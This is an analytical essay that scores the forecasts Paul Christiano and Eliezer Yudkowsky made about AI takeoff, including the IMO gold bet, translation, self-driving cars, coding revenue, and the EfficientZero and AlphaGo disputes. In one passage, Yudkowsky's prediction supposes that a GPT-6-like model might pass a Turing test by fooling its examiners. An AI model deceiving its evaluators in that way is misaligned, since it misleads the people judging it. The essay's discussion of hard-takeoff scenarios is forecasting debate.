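One more point would still not have won the bet, because the systems took up to three days over some of the problems, far beyond the students' limit. People had first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, which Christiano's terms allowed. Under the 2022 rules the result earned Yudkowsky nothing, though it did make a gold in 2025 look a good deal more likely. Christiano thought it matched his expectations fairly well. He had expected AI to manage the easier problems, geometry and certain standard kinds of algebra, and estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

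### Gold in 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted much more detailed terms on Manifold, where a market on the bet had been running since 2022. An AI had to solve enough problems completely, and it had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could write its proofs in English or in a formal language. Its makers had to choose the system before they saw the problems, and they couldn't run a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

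Traders had been arguing over whether a new model could win the bet by taking the 2024 paper late. Christiano replied on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

The two men never resolved a difference between their wordings. Christiano said he would have raised his forecast to about 10% if systems had been allowed until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems. With that deadline, a gold would earn log₂(16/10), or 0.68 bit, so roughly a third of the credit depended on the unresolved phrase.

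The phrase didn't matter to the outcome. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the Manifold market had then resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won his one bit.

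Christiano's other updates should be smaller than the headline figures, because he added in 2022 that if AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would move in the same direction but somewhat less. AI won gold in one year out of four and failed on the hardest problem. By his own terms, his probability of a hard takeoff should therefore be somewhere between 30% and 50%, other things being equal, though he didn't specify where in that range.

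He had also given part of an update before the 2025 contest, when he wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. This is consistent with an 8% forecast coming true, since progress was fast by his standards but still within the range he had allowed for. Yudkowsky gave no matching list of updates in 2022, so we can't compare his current beliefs with an earlier commitment.

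### The forecast about the hardest problem

Christiano had been more confident about a second claim, giving only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. To avoid arguments afterwards, he fixed a rule for choosing that problem. It would be problem 6, the last one on the second day, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be problem 3.

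AlphaProof's 2024 result didn't refute this claim, because AlphaProof didn't solve the problem that Christiano's rule selects. Google DeepMind said that it had solved the hardest problem of the contest, problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year, and problem 3 is usually treated as combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3. That problem was about an infinite sequence in which each term, after a certain point, counts how often the previous term has already appeared. The IMO (2024) problem sheet doesn't label the problems by subject, but Glen (2024), who worked as a coordinator at the contest, treated problem 3 as combinatorics in *Visualising combi, ft. IMO 2024/3*. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

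In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, which neither company's model solved. The event Christiano had given a 4% chance therefore did not happen in either contest, although in 2024 this was partly due to luck with the rule's wording. He had said he would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the paper. Under that version, AlphaProof would have solved the chosen problem in 2024, and it would have failed to count only because AlphaProof exceeded the time limit.

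Commenters had found weaknesses in the rule as soon as he published it. One pointed out that the people who set the problems don't care whether they are easy for a machine. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, can be proved in one line with suitable software. Christiano agreed that this might well be right. He guessed that over four contests there was about a 10% chance that such a problem would turn up in the hardest place, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Those guesses alone give about 5%, which is more than his 4%.

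Another commenter, a former silver medallist, thought Christiano had underestimated the gap between a gold medal and the hardest problem. The commenter noted that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025 AI scored 35 points and failed on the same kind of problem, but it used language models rather than the specialised solvers the commenter had in mind.

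None of this changes the number of bits. Christiano had offered Yudkowsky extra credit for also betting on the hardest problem, but the terms don't include Yudkowsky's probability for it, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires a probability from each of them. Even if Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit for being right.

### An unusually easy paper

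*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do. Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. A typical contest has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50, which he describes as "brutal". Since 2000, only one other contest had as many problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50.

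AI systems could already solve problems harder than those five. In May, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the contest showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal difficulty, which was unsurprising by then. Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability, since they had one submission per problem and made no logical slips in five long proofs.

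Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had already distinguished between results that would generate hype and results that would be informative. In *thebayesian's shortform*, the forecaster thebayesian (2025) took a similar view of Google's gold, and thought the 2024 systems might well have won gold on the 2025 exam. But thebayesian was surprised that OpenAI had won gold with what the company described as a general reasoning model.

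Yudkowsky keeps the bit, even though Epoch AI's argument is convincing about AI's abilities. Epoch AI asks what a well-informed person learned in July 2025, whereas the bet compares probabilities that the two men fixed in February 2022. Much of the surprise came between those dates. Shortly before the contest, traders on Manifold already gave a gold medal a 45% chance. At that probability, the result carried 1.2 bits of surprise, compared with 3.6 for someone who still gave it 8%.

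Christiano's 8% chance of a gold also allowed for an easy paper. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he explained that AI would get four attempts, that one of the four papers would probably be quite easy, and that this possibility accounted for most of the 8%. The easy paper is a better reason to doubt the larger updates he had planned, because they depend on how much a gold shows about what AI can do, and a gold on an easy paper shows less.

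### Should one gold medal double anyone's trust?

In his post, Christiano originally concluded from the bit that an observer who had been giving him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. If there was no gold, the observer should give Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. One reader checked this with play money. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano risks 333 at odds of about nine to one. If there is a gold, Christiano loses the bet, leaving Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If there is no gold, Christiano wins 37 from Yudkowsky and their totals hardly change.

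Another commenter objected that doubling was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have changed the weights by a factor of 1.05 for a gold and 1.005 for no gold. A gold would then be worth about 0.07 bits, a fourteenth of what Christiano had offered.

The two figures are consistent if they compare the two theories rather than the two men's forecasts. They are roughly the likelihood ratios that would result if Yudkowsky's theory of AI implied a 9.5% chance of a gold and Christiano's implied 9%. The objection therefore amounts to claiming that the two theories implied almost the same odds for mathematics contests, and that the gap between the men's forecasts of 8% and 16% came from something other than their theories.

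According to one reply to the objection, the bet compared what Christiano and Yudkowsky each came up with after a few hours of thought, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote. His own number had also risen severalfold in a week without any change in his theory, which was a larger shift than the factor of two between him and Yudkowsky.

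He had been frank about this from the start. The bet, he wrote, was mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He listed several things that it would say little about:

- **Deep facts about intelligence.** He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- **Extrapolating trends.** There was almost no trend in this field to extrapolate.
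- **Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields.** Few people had been investing in theorem proving.
- **Whether investors pour money into economically important AI before the end.** Theorem proving has little economic importance.

He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about most of these things in September. If a gold hardly bears on continuity or trends, it is hard to see why he planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 points, which would more than double the odds. He said a win would show that engineering effort mattered more than smooth scaling. That reading would have been natural if a small theorem-proving project had gone from nothing to gold. It fits less well with the actual results, since AI missed gold by a point in 2024 and two of the largest laboratories reached it a year later with language models.

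People could also take Yudkowsky's side of the bet without sharing his view of takeoff. One commenter did so in 2022 "for different reasons than him", and believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Another posted an estimate of 30%, on the intuition that the problem would be easier than people thought. That estimate scored 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky's and 1.9 more than Christiano's, and it did not depend on a theory about recursive self-improvement. Anyone who expected AI to improve quickly and smoothly would have had the same reason to bet on a gold medal.

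So the medal is better evidence about how fast AI was improving than about whether it would improve in jumps. Christiano expected both slower progress and a smoother takeoff, which made the two questions easy to confuse. After the result, one commenter admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

One bit is the right count for the question of who forecasts AI mathematics better, but it is small, and a single question can easily go either way. Suppose Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16% on each of eight independent questions. If none of the events had happened, Christiano would have come out about one bit ahead. If exactly one had happened, Yudkowsky would have led by less than a tenth of a bit, because seven small losses would have offset nearly all of his gain. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio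 of bets, but the two left no pairs of numbers to score on the other questions.

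## How have the other forecasts in the dialogues turned out?

Christiano and Yudkowsky made other forecasts in the transcripts and the public comments beneath them, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Most are Christiano's, because he was willing to give a number for almost any question. He did fairly well on the questions that came due in 2024 and badly on income from coding assistants. Very few of the results help to choose between the two views of takeoff, usually because Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano or gave no number of his own.

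| What was said | By whom | How precise | What happened by October 2026 | How far it separates the views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good real-time translation in 2024 | Christiano's median | Detailed, with no test of quality | Roughly right on quality, far too high on price | Barely |
| Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | Christiano, one in three | A probability, with no definition | No | Not at all |
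| Waymo covers half of big US cities in 2024, if Tesla fails | Christiano, 10% | A probability and a rough threshold | No | Not at all |
| Romantic chatbots won't earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earn $10 billion | Christiano; Yudkowsky leaned the other way | Clear sums, vague categories | Open | Slightly |
| One model costs over $50 billion | Yudkowsky's marker for Christiano's world | A sum, with no accounting rule | Not shown | Weakly |
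| One model costs $10 trillion | Yudkowsky's marker | The same | No | Strongly, if it happens |
| Ordinary programmers earn $20 million a year | Yudkowsky's marker | Clear enough | No | Strongly, if it happens |
| Codex earns under $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Christiano | Numerical, for one product | Far too low for coding assistants generally | Somewhat, toward Yudkowsky |
| No automated machine-learning researchers before output doubles in four years | Christiano | Clear order, vague task | Close to failing | Strongly, toward Yudkowsky, if it fails |
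| GPT-6 has a major change of architecture | Yudkowsky | He would be the judge | Unknown | A fair amount, if anyone could check |
| AI does half of 2019's programming work by about 2026 | A reader | A number for something nobody measures | Depends on the measure | Barely |

### Translation

On 4 November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried again to find near-term predictions. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano warned that he wasn't thinking hard and gave a median forecast, meaning he thought the actual result was equally likely to be better or worse. He predicted that translation would be about as good as having a bilingual speaker, one standard deviation better than average, listen and type as fast as possible. Spoken translation would probably work too, with more delay and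 at higher cost, but ordinary video calls wouldn't include it because the interface would be too much trouble.

He also guessed that Google would have a fairly large lead and give most translation away, that the cost would be about one cent a word, and that the whole area would bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

Christiano's guess about translation quality looks good. In May 2024 OpenAI showed its GPT-4o model interpreting a live conversation between English and Italian, though nobody has compared such systems with the typist he imagined. His predicted price was much too high, because GPT-4o could translate for about three thousandths of a cent per word at launch. His revenue forecast was probably too low, since investors valued one translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion that month.

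Whether he was right about video calls depends on what counts as translation. Zoom and Google Meet already offered translated captions in 2022, but Google Meet added translated speech only in 2025.

None of this is strong evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky said he would also expect a competitive market without much profit. Christiano thought he put more weight on Google and on a boring result, while Yudkowsky had a broader distribution over who would make a great product. By 2024, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the best translators, which slightly favours the broader distribution. But Christiano had correctly described the method, which was to train a big language model and then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of good translation.

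In the public comments, Christiano estimated the value of machine translation at about $100 million a year and expected annual growth closer to twofold than tenfold. He meant value rather than revenue, which can be much smaller when the product is free. Yudkowsky was more interested in the number of users, which he thought could jump even if nobody managed to charge them. Christiano replied that the numbers of users and translated words both depend heavily on how they are counted. There is no agreed published figure for the value either, so this forecast may never be scored.

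### Tesla and Waymo

Yudkowsky next asked whether Tesla would have solved self-driving and become a $3 trillion company. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024, and thought its market value would probably exceed $3 trillion if it did. In that case, he gave a two-in-three chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would also have reached a lot of cities. If Tesla failed, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would have reached about half of the big American cities.

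Multiplying these out gives four possible results:

- Both succeed: 22%.
- Only Tesla succeeds: 11%.
- Only Waymo succeeds: 7%.
- Neither succeeds: 60%.

Neither succeeded. At the end of 2024 Tesla still required drivers to watch the road and was worth around $1.3 trillion. Waymo had opened to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. So the outcome Christiano thought most likely happened. His forecast about Waymo's progress applied only if Tesla succeeded, so it can't be scored.

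A determined opponent could still dispute the first forecast, because Christiano and Yudkowsky never said whether the car had to drive without supervision, or where it had to be able to drive. Christiano wrote "FSD", and Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving, so the opponent could argue that Tesla "had FSD" in 2024. Christiano can't have meant that software, since it was already on sale when he made the forecast and he would hardly have given one-in-three odds on its existence.

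An observer can credit Christiano with sensible expectations about cars, but can't calculate a likelihood ratio between the two men because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for any of the four results.

### Romantic chatbots and self-driving cars

The public comments contain a more promising disagreement. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be especially surprised if chatbots that act as romantic partners suddenly became much more charming with the next generation of language models. Christiano expected the technology to improve first and social acceptance to follow, at different speeds in different countries. He said he would be "pretty surprised" if such chatbots earned more than $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion.

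Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI achieved "freedom-of-the-road". This isn't quite the opposite of Christiano's claim, because self-driving cars could earn $10 billion in a few easy places without being able to drive everywhere, a possibility that worried Yudkowsky. Christiano asked what "freedom-of-the-road" meant and suggested counting revenue from services like Waymo's or from self-driving trucks.

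On that measure, the cars are a long way off. Alphabet reports Waymo's revenue together with that of its other experimental businesses, and the whole group took in less than $2 billion in 2025. Romantic chatbots look closer to their lower threshold, but how close depends on which products count. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, estimated that companion apps would take in about $120 million through app stores in 2025. That estimate excludes spending on websites and by people who use a general chatbot as a partner.

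Romantic use of general chatbots could be enough to settle the forecast. If it accounted for a twentieth of the annualized revenue reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026), OpenAI alone would already have passed $1 billion and Christiano would have lost. Nobody knows the share, and he and Yudkowsky didn't say how to divide a subscription used for both homework and romance. Yudkowsky had also said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese companies were already past $1 billion, and without an agreed source of data, we can't rule out that the threshold was crossed before the two discussed it.

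### How much does one model cost?

Yudkowsky's markers for living in Christiano's world began with a discussion in September 2021, when the two considered what it would mean if Google invested $100 billion in training a model. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI had received more investment than one of TSMC's chip factories by the time the world ended. If spending on a single project passed $50 billion, he thought an outsider should weakly conclude that the world looked more like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, he thought the spending might have been about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own, which is a little over four bits of evidence.

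In the later conversation, Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that he might have to give little credit for the lower figure, a $50 billion model, because he could imagine reading that headline years before the end.

The sums that technology companies now spend on AI don't establish that the first marker has been passed. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*, put the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. These figures cover buildings, chips and other equipment for everything the companies do. The equipment lasts for years, trains many models and also serves customers.

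Suppose a company builds a $50 billion data centre that will last five years, and uses all of it for three months to train one model. An accountant would assign the model a twentieth of the data centre's cost, or $2.5 billion. Someone who thinks "invested in a model" means the price of the machines needed to train it would say $50 billion. Yudkowsky didn't specify which reading to use. No published figure shows that any model has come near his marker on the first reading, but companies seldom disclose what a single model costs.

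Christiano saw part of this problem in 2021. He thought the hypothetical $100 billion was only slightly too high for one model, but he expected several firms to divide the spending. He also expected developers to keep modifying old models until it was hard to say what a "single model" was. His own $10 trillion estimate was for the whole project of making transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, data centres and research. The four companies' two-year total of $1.1 trillion is about a ninth of that, even counting every dollar as AI spending.

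The marker about programmers' pay also changed as people repeated it. Cotra had asked whether pay in hardware and software research would reach $20 million a year for "good ppl". Yudkowsky later described it as ordinary salaries for ordinary, fairly good programmers. In 2025 newspapers reported that Meta had offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which might satisfy Cotra's wording but not Yudkowsky's. The median American software developer earned about $130,000 in 2024, so ordinary pay would have to rise about 150-fold to reach $20 million.

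None of the markers has a deadline, so their absence so far costs Christiano nothing.

### Coding income, automated research and GPT-6

Christiano's clearest miss is his forecast for Codex. Even if Codex's revenue had started at his ceiling of $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, it would have reached only $80 million in 2025. Anthropic says its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by late 2025, about six months after its general release.

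His forecast was strictly about one product, Codex, and OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023. But he was using Codex to illustrate how smoothly AI income would grow, and the market for such tools grew much faster than he described. Yudkowsky had not ruled out either stagnation or rapid adoption, so he deserves some credit for allowing for fast growth, though less than someone who had predicted it.

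A forecast about research could matter far more. When Yudkowsky asked what couldn't happen before world output had doubled in four years, one of Christiano's answers was automated researchers who could do machine-learning experiments from 2020 without human input. If AI can do such research while growth stays ordinary, that contradicts Christiano's forecast but not Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky expected the economy not to adopt most of what AI had to offer.

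That may be about to happen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An experiment from 2020 would presumably be easier. AI has arguably done what Christiano ruled out if running the experiment is enough, but not if a "researcher" must also reach conclusions that experts accept.

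Christiano said that developments capable of causing the four-year doubling could come at its start. So if automated researchers arrived in 2026, world output would have to double by about 2030, growing by an average of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. This is one of the few places in the transcripts where a reader can work out a date by which Christiano would be wrong, but he typed the example quickly and gave it no probability.

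The two men also made predictions about specific future OpenAI models. Christiano expected that GPT-5 "would foom if you ask it but take a long time". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it didn't do this, but Christiano set no limit on "a long time". Yudkowsky thought GPT-6 or something like it might pass an hour-long test of whether it seemed as smart as a person, though more by fooling the examiners than by being smart. He predicted that its architecture would have at least one major difference from GPT-3's, larger than a new way of normalizing the numbers inside the network.

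OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this forecast is still hard to score because OpenAI doesn't publish the full designs of its leading models, and Yudkowsky had preferred not to say which innovations he considered important. Companies have disclosed that they use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which changes the training more than the architecture. This slightly favours Christiano, who had said that adding layers and perhaps changing the training objective would be enough, unless GPT-6 contains something that OpenAI hasn't described.

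### Christiano's six areas

In the comments of late 2021, Christiano listed six ways in which he expected Yudkowsky to forecast badly. He thought Yudkowsky:

1. overestimated how often measurable trends break;
2. didn't know in which fields a break would be surprising;
3. was too unsure that nearly all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years;
4. was too unsure that AI would continue to scale up;
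5. overestimated DeepMind's advantage over other laboratories;
6. expected AGI too soon.

The claim about scale-up is the easiest to judge. Spending has risen enormously, as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky seemed to expect growth too. When Christiano told him that he expected training runs to keep growing, Yudkowsky replied, "I mean, why wouldn't they?" The speed of the AI industry's growth is stronger evidence for Christiano. He forecast a rise to "absurd levels quite fast", and had said in September that slow growth would be a sign of Yudkowsky's world. Yudkowsky's view was consistent with the industry either staying small or growing quickly, so it should get less credit for the growth that occurred.

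Christiano also looks right about DeepMind, at least when laboratories are judged by their best general-purpose model. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, ranked Anthropic's model first in its index in September, and OpenAI had shared the lead earlier that month. DeepMind would look stronger in a comparison of scientific work such as protein folding. A tenfold win over Google Brain on translation would have counted against Christiano, but DeepMind never achieved one, and Google merged the two laboratories in 2023. But Yudkowsky never said how likely he thought DeepMind was to stay ahead, so we can't tell how large his supposed error was.

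Forecasts about AI profits are harder to score. Yudkowsky could point to chatbots, which look like a new area and went from almost no revenue to tens of billions of dollars in a few years. But revenue isn't profit, and much of the profit has gone to Nvidia, which Christiano could note was already making money from AI chips in 2021. They would have needed to decide whether "AI profits" included profits from selling equipment to AI companies.

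The two claims about trend breaks can't be judged without a list of trends chosen beforehand, because anyone choosing a trend now can already see how it turned out. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. An observer could call that a break, or modest compared with the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind.

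Yudkowsky's timelines also remain unscored. He was drafting a story in which the world began to end in 2025, because his model didn't rule that out, but he didn't say how likely it was. In the September log, Cotra said he saw a more than two in three chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, added a note calling this a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky has accepted a date in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, that the world will end by 1 January 2030. Christiano, for his part, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and he had warned that Yudkowsky would point to "cool stuff happening" as vindication.

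### A reader's list for 2026

Because the two men had agreed on so little, one reader in 2021 asked people on both sides for concrete predictions for about 2026. Another reader, who sided more with Christiano, made seven. The boldest was that systems like Codex would do at least half of the programming work that a human would have done in 2019.

Some evidence suggests this is true. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. But Anthropic makes coding tools, and its programmers are not typical. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

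Those figures show why the share of code is a poor measure of the reader's prediction. If people write as much code as they did in 2019 and AI adds another 180%, AI writes 64% of all code, yet people still do all the work they did in 2019. To test the prediction, somebody would have to sample 2019's programming jobs and find out whether people or AI do them now. The reader also said the prediction could come true if AI code completion became very popular, and by that looser standard it has.

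The first reader offered to bet against this prediction and three others. The self-driving prediction, that at least 10% of American car trips would be autonomous, was clearly wrong as originally written. Waymo provides a few hundred thousand rides a week, while Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day. Under questioning, the second reader changed the prediction to 10% of cars being legally capable of driving themselves, or needing the driver to take over less than once in a typical trip. That version includes supervised systems and is much harder to check.

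One forecast was that chatbots would regularly pass Turing tests. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 chose the model as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona. The second reader later specified a much harder test, with competent judges and at least 30 minutes, and the first had wanted a still stricter one with hostile questioning.

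One forecast was that humanoid household robots would be on sale "in some form", though limited and underwhelming. The company 1X began taking orders for one in October 2025, at $20,000. The first reader had lost interest in the bet long before then, after realizing that a company could have sold a useless humanoid household robot in 1990.

The second reader also tried to make a vague prediction about economic growth more concrete by specifying that some reputable institute or publication would claim AI had added at least 0.5% to American or world output. The first reader found that the accounting firm PwC had already credited AI with $2 trillion of world output in 2018, or more than 2%. That claim met the condition about three years before the prediction was made.

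## Can each view explain any result after the fact?

A theory is *unfalsifiable* if no possible event would count against it. Christiano and Yudkowsky each suspected that the other's view of takeoff was close to unfalsifiable. They tested this suspicion most thoroughly in November 2021, when they argued about a game-playing program called EfficientZero.

Yudkowsky had explained his suspicion in September, in the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano. After any fast takeoff, he wrote, somebody could look back, find earlier systems that resembled the final one, and call the process "continuous on some level". For example, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but that description would have been little use as a warning.

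A gradualist can explain away a jump by switching to a smoother measure. In the public comments, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3's error at predicting text had fallen smoothly, but nobody had used that trend to predict which new abilities would appear or when. Yudkowsky called this a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth trend beneath the jumpy abilities and then promise that the abilities will be smooth next time. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast the jobs AI would do, the money people would pay for it, or its score on any existing benchmark. If he gives each of these trends a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does, his forecasts can score worse than Yudkowsky's whenever one breaks. This is a good answer if he names the trends in advance.

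A gradualist can also say that a jump happened because few people were working on the problem. One commenter objected that this depends on where people draw the boundary of a field. After a sudden takeoff, a gradualist could say that many people had worked on AI but few on the particular technology responsible. Christiano answered that anyone could say the same about solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. If small, neglected technologies often overturned big industries, the history of those industries should be full of abrupt jumps, but he thought such jumps accounted for a small share of progress.

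Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied with appeals to history either. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he said that the software industry of 1980 to 2000, when small teams beat big corporations, refuted any version of Christiano's theory that he himself could apply. Christiano said he understood that Yudkowsky couldn't apply the theory, and said he would rather make predictions.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out too little. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth until the end, so such growth didn't count against him. He also thought that "mostly the future is not all that predictable", so neither a jump nor a lull in AI would count against him much. Yet he cited past jumps as evidence that he had been right.

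### EfficientZero

EfficientZero learns to play Atari video games. According to its makers, it needed only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier system from DeepMind, had trained on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many, though MuZero seemed to play better. On 3 November Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to modern AI. He thought that MuZero belonged to the line of research most likely to lead to AGI, and that DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

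The size of the improvement was unclear. EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky argued that this was a poor measure of how far ahead it was. He wanted to know how many more frames the older method would need to catch up. The paper's first author told him by email that the team hadn't measured this because the runs would be too expensive. Gwern extended a line on one of the paper's graphs and estimated that the older method would need about four times as many frames. He compared EfficientZero with a version of MuZero that replays old frames, because the version without replays needs 20 billion frames rather than 200 million.

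Christiano could believe a fourfold gain, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that MuZero had been twice as efficient as the best method of the year before, which had been about four times as efficient as its predecessor. Yearly gains of four, two and four times would not be very surprising. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy later pointed out that gains of four, two and a hundred times would have been more surprising.

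Christiano also thought that few people had been trying. MuZero wasn't designed to learn from so little play, and it hadn't held the record on this test even when it was new. A small academic group held the record at the end of 2020 with a system called SPR. SPR was better at learning to predict the game, while MuZero was better at searching for good moves, and EfficientZero combined these strengths. He guessed that academics would have expected the combination to work well, but hadn't built it because MuZero's search is difficult to reproduce. He admitted that Yudkowsky might not trust a judgement made in hindsight.

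Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's worldview had to "either defy or excuse" a large jump. Christiano thought it had to do neither. On his view, a fourfold jump becomes steadily less likely as more people work on a problem and as earlier progress gets slower, but it never becomes impossible. If DeepMind had tried about as hard as EfficientZero's makers and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress. He would then have counted such progress as evidence against his view, but not as a refutation.

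They could therefore check DeepMind's actual effort. Beth Barnes, another participant, asked a friend who worked there, who said that DeepMind had tried the key technique before it was interested in learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published similar results within days, in a paper that barely mentioned efficiency on Atari games. So Christiano had been broadly right about two facts he didn't know when he gave his explanation, which makes it look much less like an excuse.

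Karnofsky asked why the conversation hadn't stopped once the estimate fell to four. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He considered a fourfold gain over two years normal for software, and said it "doesn't at all challenge Paul's view". On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for rushing to share exciting news without allowing for the way researchers present their own results. But he also said that a large jump was possible under his model of AI and shouldn't have happened under Christiano's, and that it mostly hadn't.

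The point is small because nobody had measured the gain properly and Yudkowsky hadn't given it a probability beforehand. Christiano agreed that it wasn't a big update and would need to be part of a larger collection. He had also found that progress on about eight of the 27 games was substantial and well above the earlier trend.

Yudkowsky made a fair point about consistency, though. If a jump on Atari is weak evidence because the work isn't profitable, then smooth progress on other unprofitable tasks should be weak evidence too. In October he had himself posted one link as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, and that he would prefer to make predictions in advance. Neither point justifies counting neglected fields only when their progress is smooth.

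### The load-bearing assumption

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano was assuming that AGI would come from mainstream, profitable research. If AGI could come from a neglected area, a gradualist could excuse a small jump there today, and the same reasoning would allow a world-ending jump there later. Christiano replied, "Something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption".

He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from little data, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than all of these, and at least a thousand times less neglected than EfficientZero. He thought investors would invest heavily in the decisive method beforehand if it had a good chance of becoming important, even if it wasn't yet the most profitable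 way to do anything.

Yudkowsky doubted this because of how humans evolved. He imagined an investor who wanted faster animals and put money into cheetahs, which relied on what he called conventional technology, such as muscles and tendons. The investor would have no reason to copy humans, who couldn't outrun a cheetah until very late, when they were intelligent enough to build vehicles. Similarly, companies might invest in profitable robots while something more like human intelligence developed elsewhere.

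Christiano thought the analogy left out the most important step. He cared more about when an AI could replace the people who design robots than about when it would make a better robot. He expected even a mediocre AGI to be very valuable for research, and so to attract heavy investment years before a much stronger one existed. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could replace robot designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or already had. They were back to their whole disagreement about takeoff, but in a more useful form, because they had identified something that must be true for Christiano's prediction to hold.

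Christiano's assumption also makes gradualism easier to test as investment grows. In 2021 he could reasonably say that hardly anybody was competing to build systems that learn Atari games from two hours of play. The largest technology companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, mostly to build capacity for AI, so nobody could explain a sudden jump in language models by saying that few people were working on them.

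### AlphaGo and transformers

The argument about AlphaGo was similar. Yudkowsky said that it added only a small amount of new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go, which he took to show that small technical changes can have sudden results. Christiano attributed much of the jump to money, since a large team at DeepMind had taken on a problem that had attracted very little investment. He wanted to plot progress against research spending as well as against time. He expected that graph to look fine, but he didn't know the history in detail, and he said he "shouldn't get too much credit" for explaining a result he already knew.

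They also disagreed about how to measure AlphaGo's jump in ability. Christiano first measured it in stones, a unit derived from the handicaps that Go players use. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched through past data until they found a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph came from 2014, before AlphaGo. This answers that worry, but the jump looked bigger when he recalculated it using Elo ratings.

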